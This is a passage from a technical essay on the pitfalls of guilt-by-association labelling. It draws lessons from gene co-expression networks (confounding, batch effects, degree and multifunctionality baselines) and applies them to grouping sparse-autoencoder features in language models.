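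Their evidence about modules is more worrying for labelling. Of the 69 clusters they found, those with an excess of marker genes held 49% of all the links in the network. Composition also affected genes with brain-specific functions the most. It explained an average of 76% of the variance for genes that regulate synaptic plasticity, compared with 61% for genes that remove methyl groups from histones, a function most cells need. A cluster of neuron genes will therefore tend to match GO terms about synapses even if its members correlate only because some samples contain more neurons. "Active in neurons" would be a fair label for such a cluster, but the label gives no reason to think that two of its genes take part in the same process.

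Mixing can also hide real relationships. Farahbod and Pavlidis built separate networks for 64 types of neuron and found 7,678 links that appeared in at least ten of them, connecting 464 genes. In bulk tissue, about a third of these linked pairs were in the top 5% of correlations, but 37% were below the median. The mismatch was larger in *Single-Cell Co-expression Analysis Reveals Distinct Functional Modules, Co-regulation Mechanisms and Clinical Outcomes*, which compared 430 cells from five patients' brain tumours with 120 bulk tumours. More than 90% of the co-expressed pairs were unique to one data set. The correlation between *REST* and *ROCK2* was 0.85 across tumours and almost exactly 0 across cells. For *ATP9B* and *MORC4*, it was 0.04 across tumours and 0.97 across cells. Mixing is unlikely to explain all of this, since single-cell measurements are noisy and the patients were different.

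Researchers can estimate cell type proportions and subtract their effect, or compute correlations within a single cell type. A recent study of arterial plaque, *Multi‐omics integration and machine learning identify an ACKR1+ endothelial cell‐based lactate‐immune signature*, did both. In a simulation of 50 samples in *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks*, subtracting the proportions removed the false correlations between marker genes and kept the true ones among three genes that responded to a treatment. Correction is harder in real tissue. When Farahbod and Pavlidis removed the part of each gene's expression that the markers predicted, two clusters known from single neurons became distinct again, but overall agreement with the single-neuron networks did not significantly improve.

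### Batch effects and hidden factors

Samples also differ in how laboratories handle them. A batch effect is a difference between groups of samples processed separately, perhaps on different days or machines. If the RNA in one batch has partly broken down, every gene sensitive to breakdown will have low readings in that batch, and those genes will correlate. *Normalizing RNA-Sequencing Data by Modeling Hidden Covariates with Prior Knowledge* warns that such artefacts produce false links in guilt by association. A researcher who has a record of the cause, such as a score for RNA quality, can subtract its effect. Often the cause is unrecorded, which makes it a hidden factor.

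Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, estimated the hidden factors from the expression table itself. They computed its top p principal components, L₁ to Lₚ, regressed each gene's levels Eᵢ on them, and kept what was left over:

Êᵢ = Eᵢ − (μᵢ + βᵢ₁L₁ + … + βᵢₚLₚ).

They reason that most genes are truly co-expressed with only a few others, so a pattern that runs through thousands of genes is probably an artefact. They prove this for scale-free networks, which is a weakness because the evidence that gene networks are scale-free is poor.

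They tested the correction on eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples each, and counted a link as correct if the two genes belonged to the same known pathway. The correction lowered the share of false links in most tissues, though only moderately in lung. Subtracting RNA quality alone made little difference. The full correction did not increase the share of true links that the networks recovered.

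A broad pattern can also reflect real biology, such as differences in cell proportions. Parsana and colleagues warn that their method may remove real signal when part of the true network is densely connected, or when the samples differ greatly, as cancerous and normal tissue do. Cote, Young and Huckins (2022) found signs of this in *Comparison of confound adjustment methods in the construction of gene co-expression networks*, which compared five corrections with no correction on seven data sets. Removing principal components lowered the share of false links in two of the three tissues that both studies used, but it raised the share of true links missed. It also gave a lower AUROC than no correction for telling related from unrelated gene pairs. None of the five methods clearly beat no correction. A method that deletes most links will usually delete many false ones, so a low false discovery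 rate is weak evidence for a correction unless the network also keeps its true links.

### Mixtures of text

A collection of text is a mixture too. Take two features that each fire in 1% of blocks of prose and 60% of blocks of code, and suppose that within each kind of text they fire independently. With 10,000 blocks of each kind, the expected counts are:

| | Prose | Code | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
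| Blocks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Each feature fires | 100 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Both fire | 1 | 3,600 | 3,601 |
| Both expected by chance | 1 | 3,600 | 1,860 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

Over all the text, the two features fire together nearly twice as often as chance predicts. If one fires, the block is almost certainly code, which makes the other likely to fire. A stratified analysis, which computes phi separately for each kind of text, shows that nothing else connects them. This is equivalent to studying one cell type at a time, but it takes much less work for features because it only requires sorting the text and counting again.

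The overall phi also depends on the mixture the researcher chose. Phi rises to 0.49 if code makes up 10% of the blocks and falls to 0.13 if it makes up 90%, even though the features behave the same within each kind of text.

Block length has an even larger effect. A feature that fires at random on about 1 in 280 tokens of code will fire at least once in 60% of 256-token code blocks. If it fires on about 1 in 25,000 tokens of prose, it will fire in 1% of prose blocks of that length. Counting the same two features token by token gives a phi of only about 0.002 over all the text. Topic therefore inflates phi mostly for features that fire in a large share of the units counted, and longer blocks increase that share even for features that fire on few tokens.

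Topic alone could produce the lobes that Li and colleagues found by counting joint firings in blocks of 256 tokens. They define features as functionally related if they tend to fire together within a document, so features that share a topic can meet the definition. But the lobes are not evidence that their members do similar work in the model's computation. One could look for such evidence by recomputing phi on code alone and checking which features still tend to fire together.

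For some purposes the shared topic is the right label. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) describes a way to find the themes of a set of documents by counting how often each feature fires strongly in each document, after a language model has filtered out features that have little to do with topic, such as those for grammar. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses k-means to merge the features of a large SAE into a smaller number of topics. Someone who wants topics should leave the differences between kinds of text in the data, because those differences reveal the topics. "Code" would be a correct label for the two features in the table, but "keeps track of open brackets" would be justified only if they stayed correlated within code.

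Choosing the strata takes judgement. Code includes web pages and database queries, so a correlation within code may still come from a mixture of languages. But if the strata are too narrow, they can remove the variation that a correlation depends on. Among blocks that all contain an opening bracket, for example, two features that detect opening brackets would both fire every time. Removing too many principal components carries the same risk.

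### Position, frequency and competition

Token position can also be a hidden factor. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies features whose activation depends on how far the token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input. The researchers argue that a model always needs this information, for example to judge when a full stop is due. Tracking position is then the real function of those features, but position can confound comparisons between other features. For example, a feature for greetings and one for capital letters may both fire early in a text without having anything else in common. Stratifying by position would separate the effect of shared position from that of shared function.

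Very frequent features cause a different problem, because they fire alongside almost everything. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined a feature that fires on 20% of tokens and could find no meaning in it. Most of the rarer, interpretable features fired only when it did. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) filtered a driving model's features by frequency before correlating them, dropping 125 of the 384 for firing in fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one for firing in more than half. This filtering avoids unreliable correlations but leaves about a third of the features without a group.

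Phi stays low between a rare feature and a common one, even when the rare feature fires only alongside the common one, so clustering by phi will tend to group features of similar frequency. Gene data has a related problem. *Addressing the mean-correlation relationship in co-expression analysis* shows, in nine human tissues, that the distribution of correlations depends on how strongly the genes are expressed, and that a suitable normalisation removes this dependence.

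Some SAEs also make features compete. The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so when one feature enters the top k, another drops out. A negative correlation between two features may therefore mean only that they were competing for the last place. Because the number of active features never changes, each feature's covariances with all the others must add up to minus its own variance. If every feature fires equally often, each feature's phi values with the others add up to −1. If one feature has a phi of 0.5 with each of ten others, its values with the rest must then add up to −6. Spread evenly over 16,000 features, that is a negligible −0.0004 each, but most of the negative correlation is probably with features that are often close to the cutoff.

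Competition can also determine which features are available to group. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in an SAE for Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, a minority of features with highly variable inputs took nearly all the places in the top k. Even after the researchers subtracted the average activation, 71% of the features never reached the top k.

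*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the fixed k as a drawback, since difficult tokens may need more features than easy ones. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the n × k largest activations over a batch of n tokens. This lets a token have more or fewer than k active features, but during training, whether a feature is active at one token also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Anyone comparing co-activation between two SAEs should first check whether both SAEs choose their active features in the same way.

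### Splitting and absorption

Co-activation can also fail to group related features. One cause is feature splitting, where a concept that has one feature in a small SAE may have several in a larger one, as when "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A token cannot start with both, so the two features should almost never fire together, even though "starts with L" would describe both.

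*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes a way to prevent some splitting during training. The featurizer's units are small blocks of directions, and overlapping blocks compete for the same input. If two blocks overlap enough, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. This would leave fewer split pairs to find, but it can't help someone studying an existing SAE.

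Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a separate feature for "short" fires instead. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to spell the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect once they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

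The sparsity penalty explains this. "Short" always starts with "s", so an SAE with separate features for the two concepts has to fire both. If each has a direction of length 1 and an activation of 1, the penalty is 2 units. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short".

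Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. Absorption appeared when they changed the data so that one concept, present 5% of the time, occurred only when a second concept, present 25% of the time, was also present. The true phi between the two concepts is 0.40. After absorption, the first feature fires 5% of the time and the second fires only in the 20% of cases where the second concept occurs without the first. The features therefore never overlap, and their phi is −0.11. A researcher who clustered them would see a weak negative relation between a general concept and its special case.

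To measure absorption in real models, they trained simple classifiers to read a token's first letter from the activations. They then looked for tokens that the classifier got right but the main first-letter features missed, and where ablating one other feature had by far the largest effect on spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds built for Gemma 2 2B, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts, because it ignores cases where several features absorb together or the main feature fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that measures each feature's contribution to the classifier directly, without ablation.

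*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes another problem with how SAEs represent general and specific concepts, which occurs when an SAE has too few features for all the concepts. If only one feature is available for a general concept and its special case, the reconstruction error is lowest when the feature points somewhere between the general concept alone and the two combined. The feature then mixes two correlated concepts, and no grouping method can separate them.

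Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a case where the general concept replaces its special cases, as when "fruit" stands in for apple, banana and pear. They assume a penalty of λ for each active feature. If k special cases are present, and each differs from the general concept by an amount α, separate features cost kλ and leave no error. One shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared feature is cheaper when

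λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. This result suggests that the level of detail in a set of features depends partly on a penalty the trainer chose.

Researchers have tried to recover these hierarchies by looking for features that fire only when a more general one does. Cao and colleagues show that this produces false pairs. For example, a feature for time expressions, such as "today" and "morning", was active at a very low level whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore also require both features to point toward the more specific concept's direction. Their own SAE allows a specific feature to fire only when its assigned parent does. This makes the hierarchy easy to read, but joint firing is then no evidence that parent and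 child are related, because the design requires it.

### Concepts that vary continuously

In a model's activations, the values of a continuous concept such as temperature often lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. An SAE can cover a manifold with many features that each respond to a small part of it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a family of features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for counting the characters in a line of text, and compared them to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in a particular location. The features for 10 and for 60 characters, like those for Monday and Thursday, are unlikely to fire together.

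Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, it uses a small, fixed set of features that are active for every value. In shattering, it divides the values among features that hardly overlap. In dilution, it spreads them over many partly redundant features. In tests on artificial shapes, the number of features allowed to fire at once determined which of the three occurred. The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Features for the same concept can therefore have positive, negative or mixed correlations, depending on the SAE's training.

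Decoder directions are also an imperfect guide to which features tile the same range. Neighbouring tiles should point in similar directions, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found some support for this in an image model, where many features had a very close neighbour. But in one language-model SAE, the researchers inspected a set of features with very close neighbours and found that all of those neighbours were dead. Tiles at opposite ends of a range also need not point in similar directions.

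Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the relation between two features once all the others are taken into account. They then look for groups with strong couplings of either sign, so features that exclude one another can end up together.

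They compared this with four simpler measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder angle and the Pearson correlation of activations, the standard measure for genes, separated them less clearly. The test was small and favourable, with only nine features, all chosen in advance. On a full SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

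Counting negative relations makes topic a problem again. If one feature fires in 60% of code blocks and 1% of prose blocks, and another does the reverse, their phi is −0.41, and a method that ignores the sign would treat them as related. The Ising model can correct for this only if it includes other features that indicate whether the text is code. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the pattern of co-activation less clear.

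## Can the label of one member be passed to the others?

Suppose a module has thirty genes, and biologists know that twenty of them help to build ribosomes. Only an experiment can establish whether the other ten do too, but researchers can estimate how often such guesses are right without running one. They hide some labels they already have, guess them from the remaining ones, and count how many they recover. Wolfe and colleagues used a similar test in their survey of GO and got encouraging scores. Later work showed that a predictor can get much of such a score without any information about which genes are linked.

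### Scoring a guess

Researchers use cross-validation to score guilt by association for one function, such as DNA repair. They divide the genes known to have the function into several parts and hide the labels of one part. An algorithm then ranks all the genes without a visible label. The prediction is good if the genes with hidden labels rank above the genes that lack the function. The researchers repeat this with each part hidden in turn and average the results.

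O'Meara, Ballouz and colleagues (2016), in *Ligand Similarity Complements Sequence, Physical Interaction, and Co-Expression for Gene Function Prediction*, write out the simplest predictor, neighbour voting. As before, aᵢᵤ is the strength of the link between genes i and u, and kᵢ is the node degree of gene i. Let y(u, f) be 1 if gene u has a visible label for function f, and 0 otherwise. Then

vote(i, f) = Σᵤ aᵢᵤ y(u, f) / kᵢ,

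which is the share of the gene's links that go to genes with the function. They compare it with a much cruder predictor:

degree(i, f) = kᵢ.

The function f doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this predictor makes no use of the labels and gives the same ranking for DNA repair, vision and digestion.

A network of eight genes shows why the comparison matters. Genes A, B, C and D all link to one another. Genes E, F, G and H form a ring around them, and each has one link inward: E to A, F to B, G to C and H to D. The inner genes have four links each and the outer genes have three. There are four functions, each belonging to a different set of three inner genes. For the function that belongs to A, B and C, we hide A's label.

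| Gene | Neighbours with a visible label | Node degree |
|---|---|---|
| A (hidden member) | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| F and G | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| E and H | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Both predictors rank A above four of the five non-members and tie it with D. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5/5 = 0.9. The network is symmetrical, so both predictors score 0.9 for every function, whichever member's label is hidden. Neighbour voting only picks out the inner genes here, which node degree does equally well, although an AUROC of 0.9 would normally be counted as a success for guilt by association. The four functions differ only in which inner gene lacks them, and neither predictor can identify that gene.

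### One ranking for every function

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, argued that real gene networks behave much like this. They began with multifunctionality, the extent to which a gene has many functional annotations, and measured it by

M(i) = Σ 1/(n_f · m_f), summed over the functions f of gene i,

where n_f genes have function f and m_f genes lack it. The weights come from the AUROC. When a gene with function f moves up the list past a gene without it, the AUROC for f rises by 1/(n_f · m_f). M(i) adds up these gains over all the gene's functions, so sorting the genes by M gives the highest mean AUROC that any single list can achieve.

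That list had a mean AUROC of 0.90 over the GO groups for human genes, while the scores in Wolfe and colleagues' survey centred near 0.7. (The paper's methods section says the analysis used the 1,838 groups with 20 to 1,000 genes. A figure caption gives the number as 10,127, which is the total according to the methods section.) The result is circular by design, because Gillis and Pavlidis built the list from the same annotations it predicts, and they don't propose it as a method. It matters because any property of genes that correlates with M will look like a good predictor of almost everything.

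The list also did well on annotations it was not built from. Its mean AUROC was 0.76 across 4,069 sets of disease genes from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic conditions. For Alzheimer's disease it scored 0.78, while a sophisticated algorithm using protein interactions scored 0.74. These tests are not fully independent of GO either, because once a gene is implicated in a disease, more people study it and it gains more GO terms.

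Node degree correlates only weakly with multifunctionality. In a human co-expression network, the rank correlation between a gene's degree and its number of GO terms was 0.28, but that was enough to make degree a competitive predictor. The table gives the GO results for GeneMANIA, a tool for predicting gene function, and a support vector machine (SVM), a general-purpose classifier. The SVM rows use a classification rate that can be read much like an AUROC.

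| Network | Algorithm | Full network | Degree alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | GeneMANIA | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Protein interactions | SVM | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Co-expression | GeneMANIA | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Co-expression | SVM | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so degree alone gives about two thirds of GeneMANIA's improvement over guessing on protein interactions and a little under half on co-expression. GeneMANIA's first step is already meant to correct for degree. With the SVM, using the full network gave slightly worse results than using degree alone.

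On protein interactions, the GO groups that GeneMANIA predicted best were also almost exactly those that degree predicted best, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two scores across groups. The best-predicted functions are therefore often those whose groups are full of hubs, and a biologist could mistake this for evidence that the network is especially informative about them.

To separate the two effects for a particular group, Gillis and Pavlidis generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its degree but had different neighbours. They scored the group on each random network and counted how often its score was at least as high as on the real one. One GO group scored 0.67 on the real network, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 random networks matched that. Another scored 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks did as well, so the evidence for guilt by association was weaker for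 this group despite its higher score.

An average can also hide the effect of degree. In a co-expression network that kept all the correlations instead of only the strongest, degree had a mean AUROC of 0.52, while a nearest-neighbour method reached 0.71. But the best-predicted groups were those whose degree score was far from 0.5 in either direction. Some groups consisted mostly of high-degree genes and others mostly of low-degree genes, so their scores cancelled out in the mean. This is weaker evidence against the links than the table above, since genes with a similar degree may also share a function. Researchers should still look at the degree score of each group as well as the average.

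Gillis and Pavlidis went further and wrote that we can never rule out multifunctionality as the whole explanation for a computationally assigned function. That seems too strong, because their own random networks turned up a group whose score could not plausibly be explained by degree. They also give practical advice that is easier to accept. Biologists should compare a ranked list of candidates with the multifunctionality ranking and, if the two are similar, should not assume that the candidates are specific to the function.

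### A few links that carry the score

A network can beat the degree baseline and still say little about most genes, because a handful of links may produce its score. Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule*, looked for such links using average precision, which gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the list. If the k hidden members of a group have ranks r₁ < r₂ < … < r_k, then

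AP = (1/k) Σ i/rᵢ.

A single hidden member in 20th place gives an AP of 0.05. This emphasis on the top ranks suits a biologist who can test only the top twenty candidates, but it makes the score fragile. Suppose one of ten hidden members ranks first among 6,200 genes and the other nine are scattered at random. The AP is about 0.10, more than 30 times its value if all ten were scattered, while the AUROC is only 0.55. If one link put that gene in first place, deleting the link would remove nearly all of the AP.

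They checked for this in a yeast network with 72,481 links, which they had assembled from several sources of interaction data. They deleted each link in turn and rescored 1,746 GO groups. Most deletions changed almost nothing, but removing a group's most important link lowered its score by 39% on average. That average includes some groups whose scores fell below the level expected by chance, which counts as a loss of more than 100%. Capping those losses at 100% lowers the average to 24%. One group, for making polysaccharides in the cell, had 27 links among its members and over 1,200 to other genes, but most of its score came from a single link.

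Gillis and Pavlidis call a link critical if a group's score depends heavily on it, and exceptional if it is critical for many groups. Exceptional links tend to join two multifunctional genes. If both genes have the same 50 GO terms, the link between them helps predict 50 groups. When Gillis and Pavlidis ranked the yeast links by their total effect, the top 350 gave better predictions than the other 72,131 together.

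Small networks of mouse genes were built from scratch by linking the pairs that shared the most Gene Ontology terms. One with only 23 links among 45 genes matched the mean average precision (0.047) of a real network with 4.5 million links.

The 23 mouse links were selected using the annotations themselves, and some of them do not exist in any real network. The 350 yeast links were selected because they did best on the same score used to judge the network. These results show that a network can get an ordinary score from very few links, so the score is a poor summary of the whole network. They don't show that the remaining links are meaningless. Removing the exceptional links from the yeast network significantly lowered its score but left some functional information behind. In the mouse data, 26 of the top 100 links derived from the annotations did exist in the best of the real networks, and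 removing them reduced the score by 15%.

Protein complexes were the exception. Their 91 GO terms had a mean AP of 0.33, far above other groups. The members of a complex nearly all link to one another, so losing one link makes little difference. The ribosome, Eisen and colleagues' best example, is such a complex. But a high score for complexes only supports predicting that a gene belongs to a complex when it links to most of the members, not when it has a single link.

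A simulation by Gillis and Pavlidis suggests how exceptional links arise. They generated 100,000 random networks, each with 1,000 genes, and scored them on random groups of 20. The 876 networks with the highest scores tended to share certain links, and a network made of just 24 of those links also scored well. A random network evidently gets a high score more easily from a few links that help by chance than from small improvements throughout. The same could happen when a researcher tries many ways of building a network and keeps the one with the best score.

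Testing every link takes a lot of computing, so one suggested shortcut is to delete half the links, preferentially keeping those of genes with few links, and score the network again. In yeast and in human protein data, the scores hardly changed. If a network's score stays almost the same after half its links are removed, that score doesn't support a claim about the quality of the network as a whole.

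### What pooling and better baselines achieved

The most useful reply to these criticisms has been to combine more data. O'Meara and colleagues, including Gillis, pooled 42 RNA sequencing experiments with 940 samples into one co-expression network. They ranked the correlations within each experiment before adding them up, so that no single experiment could dominate. They also used a network linking proteins that interact directly or indirectly, and another linking proteins that bind similar chemicals. All three networks covered the same 1,131 proteins.

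| Network | Neighbour voting | Degree alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled co-expression | 0.62 | about 0.52 |
| Extended protein interactions | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Similar binding chemicals | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Protein interactions have the highest score, but the other two networks improve more on the score from degree alone. Adding the chemical network raised the score of co-expression to 0.71 and that of protein interactions to 0.72. Adding more of the same data helps less. O'Meara and colleagues extrapolate that co-expression alone would need millions more samples to match the gain from the chemical data. The proteins are an unusual set, though, because all of them have known binding chemicals and 353 are kinases, a family that makes up most of the links in the chemical network.

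They also tried to reproduce each network's average precision with as few links as possible. For protein interactions, 27 links were enough, but the AUROC from those links was close to chance. Pooled co-expression could not be reduced this way, because its score had already dropped when they kept only the strongest 1% of its links. Node degree can distort AUROC, and a few exceptional links can distort average precision, but pooled co-expression held up reasonably well against both problems. The signal that remains after these checks is real but modest, with a score of 0.62, some way below the 0.7 that researchers in this field usually call good.

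Gillis and Pavlidis had themselves found a larger gain in their 2011 paper. They combined many co-expression networks, keeping only the links stronger than the two genes' degrees predicted, and reached 0.70, against 0.55 for degree alone. Degree baselines have since become fairly routine. *CoCoCoNet*, a website for comparing co-expression across species, averages correlations over many data sets and lets users compare a gene group's score with the score from degree alone.

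In *State of the interactomes*, Wright, Colton and colleagues (2024) included the baseline in their evaluation of 45 human gene and protein networks. For GO terms, they reported the neighbour-voting score alongside the score from node degree. For disease genes, they spread a score through the network from some of a disease's known genes and checked whether the remaining known genes ranked highly. They repeated this on 50 shuffled versions of the network that preserved every gene's degree, and measured how far the real result exceeded the shuffled ones. Large networks that combine many sources did best, and a network containing only the links found in at least two of the 15 best networks did better still. The ranking of networks stayed much the same when they were tested on genetic findings published after the networks were built.

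Their survey also shows why such baselines are necessary. The number of networks in which a gene appears correlates at 0.80 with the number of papers that cite the gene. The databases report 80% of all possible links among the 266 most cited genes, but only 0.1% among 480 genes with a single citation each. This partly reflects what biologists choose to study and partly what instruments can detect, because highly expressed genes also appear in more networks. After Wright and colleagues adjusted for expression, the correlation with citations was still 0.59.

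Even a comparison with degree-preserving networks can let degree back in when someone ranks the candidates. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* counts how many neighbours of a protein have a given function, n, and compares this with the mean n̄ and standard deviation σ over 2,000 such networks. The usual summary is z = (n − n̄)/σ, but this favours proteins with few links, for which σ is tiny. The study therefore ranks candidates by how far n exceeds n̄ + 5σ. Two invented proteins show the difference, taking σ to be the square root of n̄:

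| | Neighbours with the function | Expected | z | Excess over n̄ + 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein with few links | 2 | 0.02 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Hub | 40 | 15 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The z-score ranks the protein with few links first, and the excess ranks the hub first. Only a protein with many neighbours can have a large excess, so ranking by excess is biased towards hubs. Neither ranking is neutral, and a biologist who can afford ten experiments would benefit from looking at both.

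### Attention links in models of the cell

The same problem has already come up in interpreting neural networks. Geneformer and scGPT, another model of gene expression in single cells, treat each gene roughly as a language model treats a token. Their attention weights control how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another. Researchers have taken these weights as links between genes, hoping to learn which genes regulate which.

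*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this against experiments that turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells, a human cell line. For each of 280 such genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the strength of their attention link to it and checked whether the genes whose expression had changed were near the top. The attention links came from a layer of Geneformer chosen beforehand using other data. They had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for plain correlation between the genes' expression levels.

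Ranking the genes by their variance scored 0.881, which beat two predictors that used the link to the gene the biologists had knocked down. Like node degree, variance gives the same ranking whichever gene is knocked down, so it uses no information about the experiment.

To test whether the attention links contained information that variance missed, Kendiukhov trained a model to predict the changed genes from each gene's mean expression, its variance, and how often the measurement failed to detect it. The model scored 0.895. Adding the attention links lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. With nearly 560,000 pairs of genes, the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.005.

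In a second cell line, RPE1, which comes from the retina, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658 over 1,251 experiments. Most of attention's advantage came from tracking the properties of single genes more closely, rather than from learning something about regulation that correlation misses. Variance scored 0.866 in the same cells, the three gene properties together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised this by 0.0001. When Kendiukhov compared changed genes only with unchanged genes that had similar properties, attention fell to 0.568 and correlation to 0.561. In a further K562 data set, where biologists had switched genes on instead of turning them down, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

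The test does favour variance to some extent. Changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others, and a gene that varies a lot may respond to almost any disturbance. Turning down a gene also has indirect effects, so even a perfect list of the genes it directly regulates might not score well. Kendiukhov acknowledges that predicting the outcome of an experiment is different from identifying direct regulation, and that the study has no positive control (a known case of regulation that the method should find). Attention in the later layers did recover known pairs of regulators and targets, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. The study is therefore strong evidence against using attention links to predict which genes will respond, but weaker evidence that attention contains no information about regulation.

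### Frequent features as hubs

In a network of SAE features, the most likely counterparts of hub genes are features that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Whether dense features become hubs depends on the affinity measure. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens will also fire on about 30% of the tokens where any unrelated feature fires, so its overlap coefficient with every unrelated feature will be around 0.3. With phi or PMI, which correct for frequency, a dense feature has a high degree only if its firing correlates with that of many other features.

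A researcher can check this by correlating frequency with degree in their network. The check is useful because degree is harmful only to the extent that it tracks something that makes labels easy to guess. Across 47 human co-expression networks, Gillis and Pavlidis found a correlation of 0.96 between how well the degree-only predictor performed and how closely degree tracked multifunctionality.

Dense features don't seem to be mere noise, which is a reason not to simply delete them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports an experiment in which a new SAE was trained on a model's activations after all the directions that dense features use had been removed. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When the directions of an equal number of ordinary features were removed instead, dense features appeared as usual. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's own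 activations.

Some features also resemble multifunctional genes because their apparent meaning changes from text to text. One pair in Gemma 2 2B seems to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers increased the activity of one feature or the other while the model continued a text, then used a language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the clearest effects, the judgement was uncertain in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

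So a label written from one document could be wrong for the next, and passing it to other members of a group would spread the error. The researchers acknowledge that these features may have one constant meaning that is hard to put into words. They could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

The comparison with genes is weaker for labels, because a gene may have dozens of GO terms while a feature usually gets one label. Suppose every feature has exactly one label and all labels are equally common. Any fixed ranking of the features then has a mean AUROC of exactly 0.5, because placing a feature with one label ahead of a feature with another raises the first label's AUROC and lowers the second's by the same amount. A single ranking can reach 0.90 only if the labels overlap. They may overlap when researchers match features to a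 database such as GO, as Kendiukhov did in a separate SAE study of Geneformer, or when a judge accepts both "code" and "Python" for the same feature.

Even with one label per feature, how often a feature fires can predict a particular label well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 features have the label "punctuation and formatting", and 80 of those 100 are among the 200 features that fire most often. A predictor that only checks whether a feature is in the top 200 has an AUROC of 0.83 for this label. If guilt by association scores 0.85, the groups may have contributed very little.

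A label that comes from a feature's group should therefore be more accurate than a guess based on the feature's frequency or degree. Comparing two separate scores is a crude test, since the groups could score lower than frequency and still contain information that frequency lacks. A better test, using Kendiukhov's method, would be to predict hidden labels from frequency and degree, then add the labels of the other group members to the predictor and check whether its predictions improve for features it was not trained on.

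In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that a simple baseline outperformed a method that required training several SAEs. They studied 141 features of an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and wanted to know in advance which ones a language model would judge to have a recognisable pattern. The first method retrained the SAE from different random starts and favoured the features that reappeared. It had an average precision of 0.40. The baseline scored each feature by the share of its firings that fell on the amino acid where it fired most. It had an average precision of 0.77 and needed only one SAE. They thought of this baseline after seeing results from the same 141 features, so its lead may shrink on new ones.

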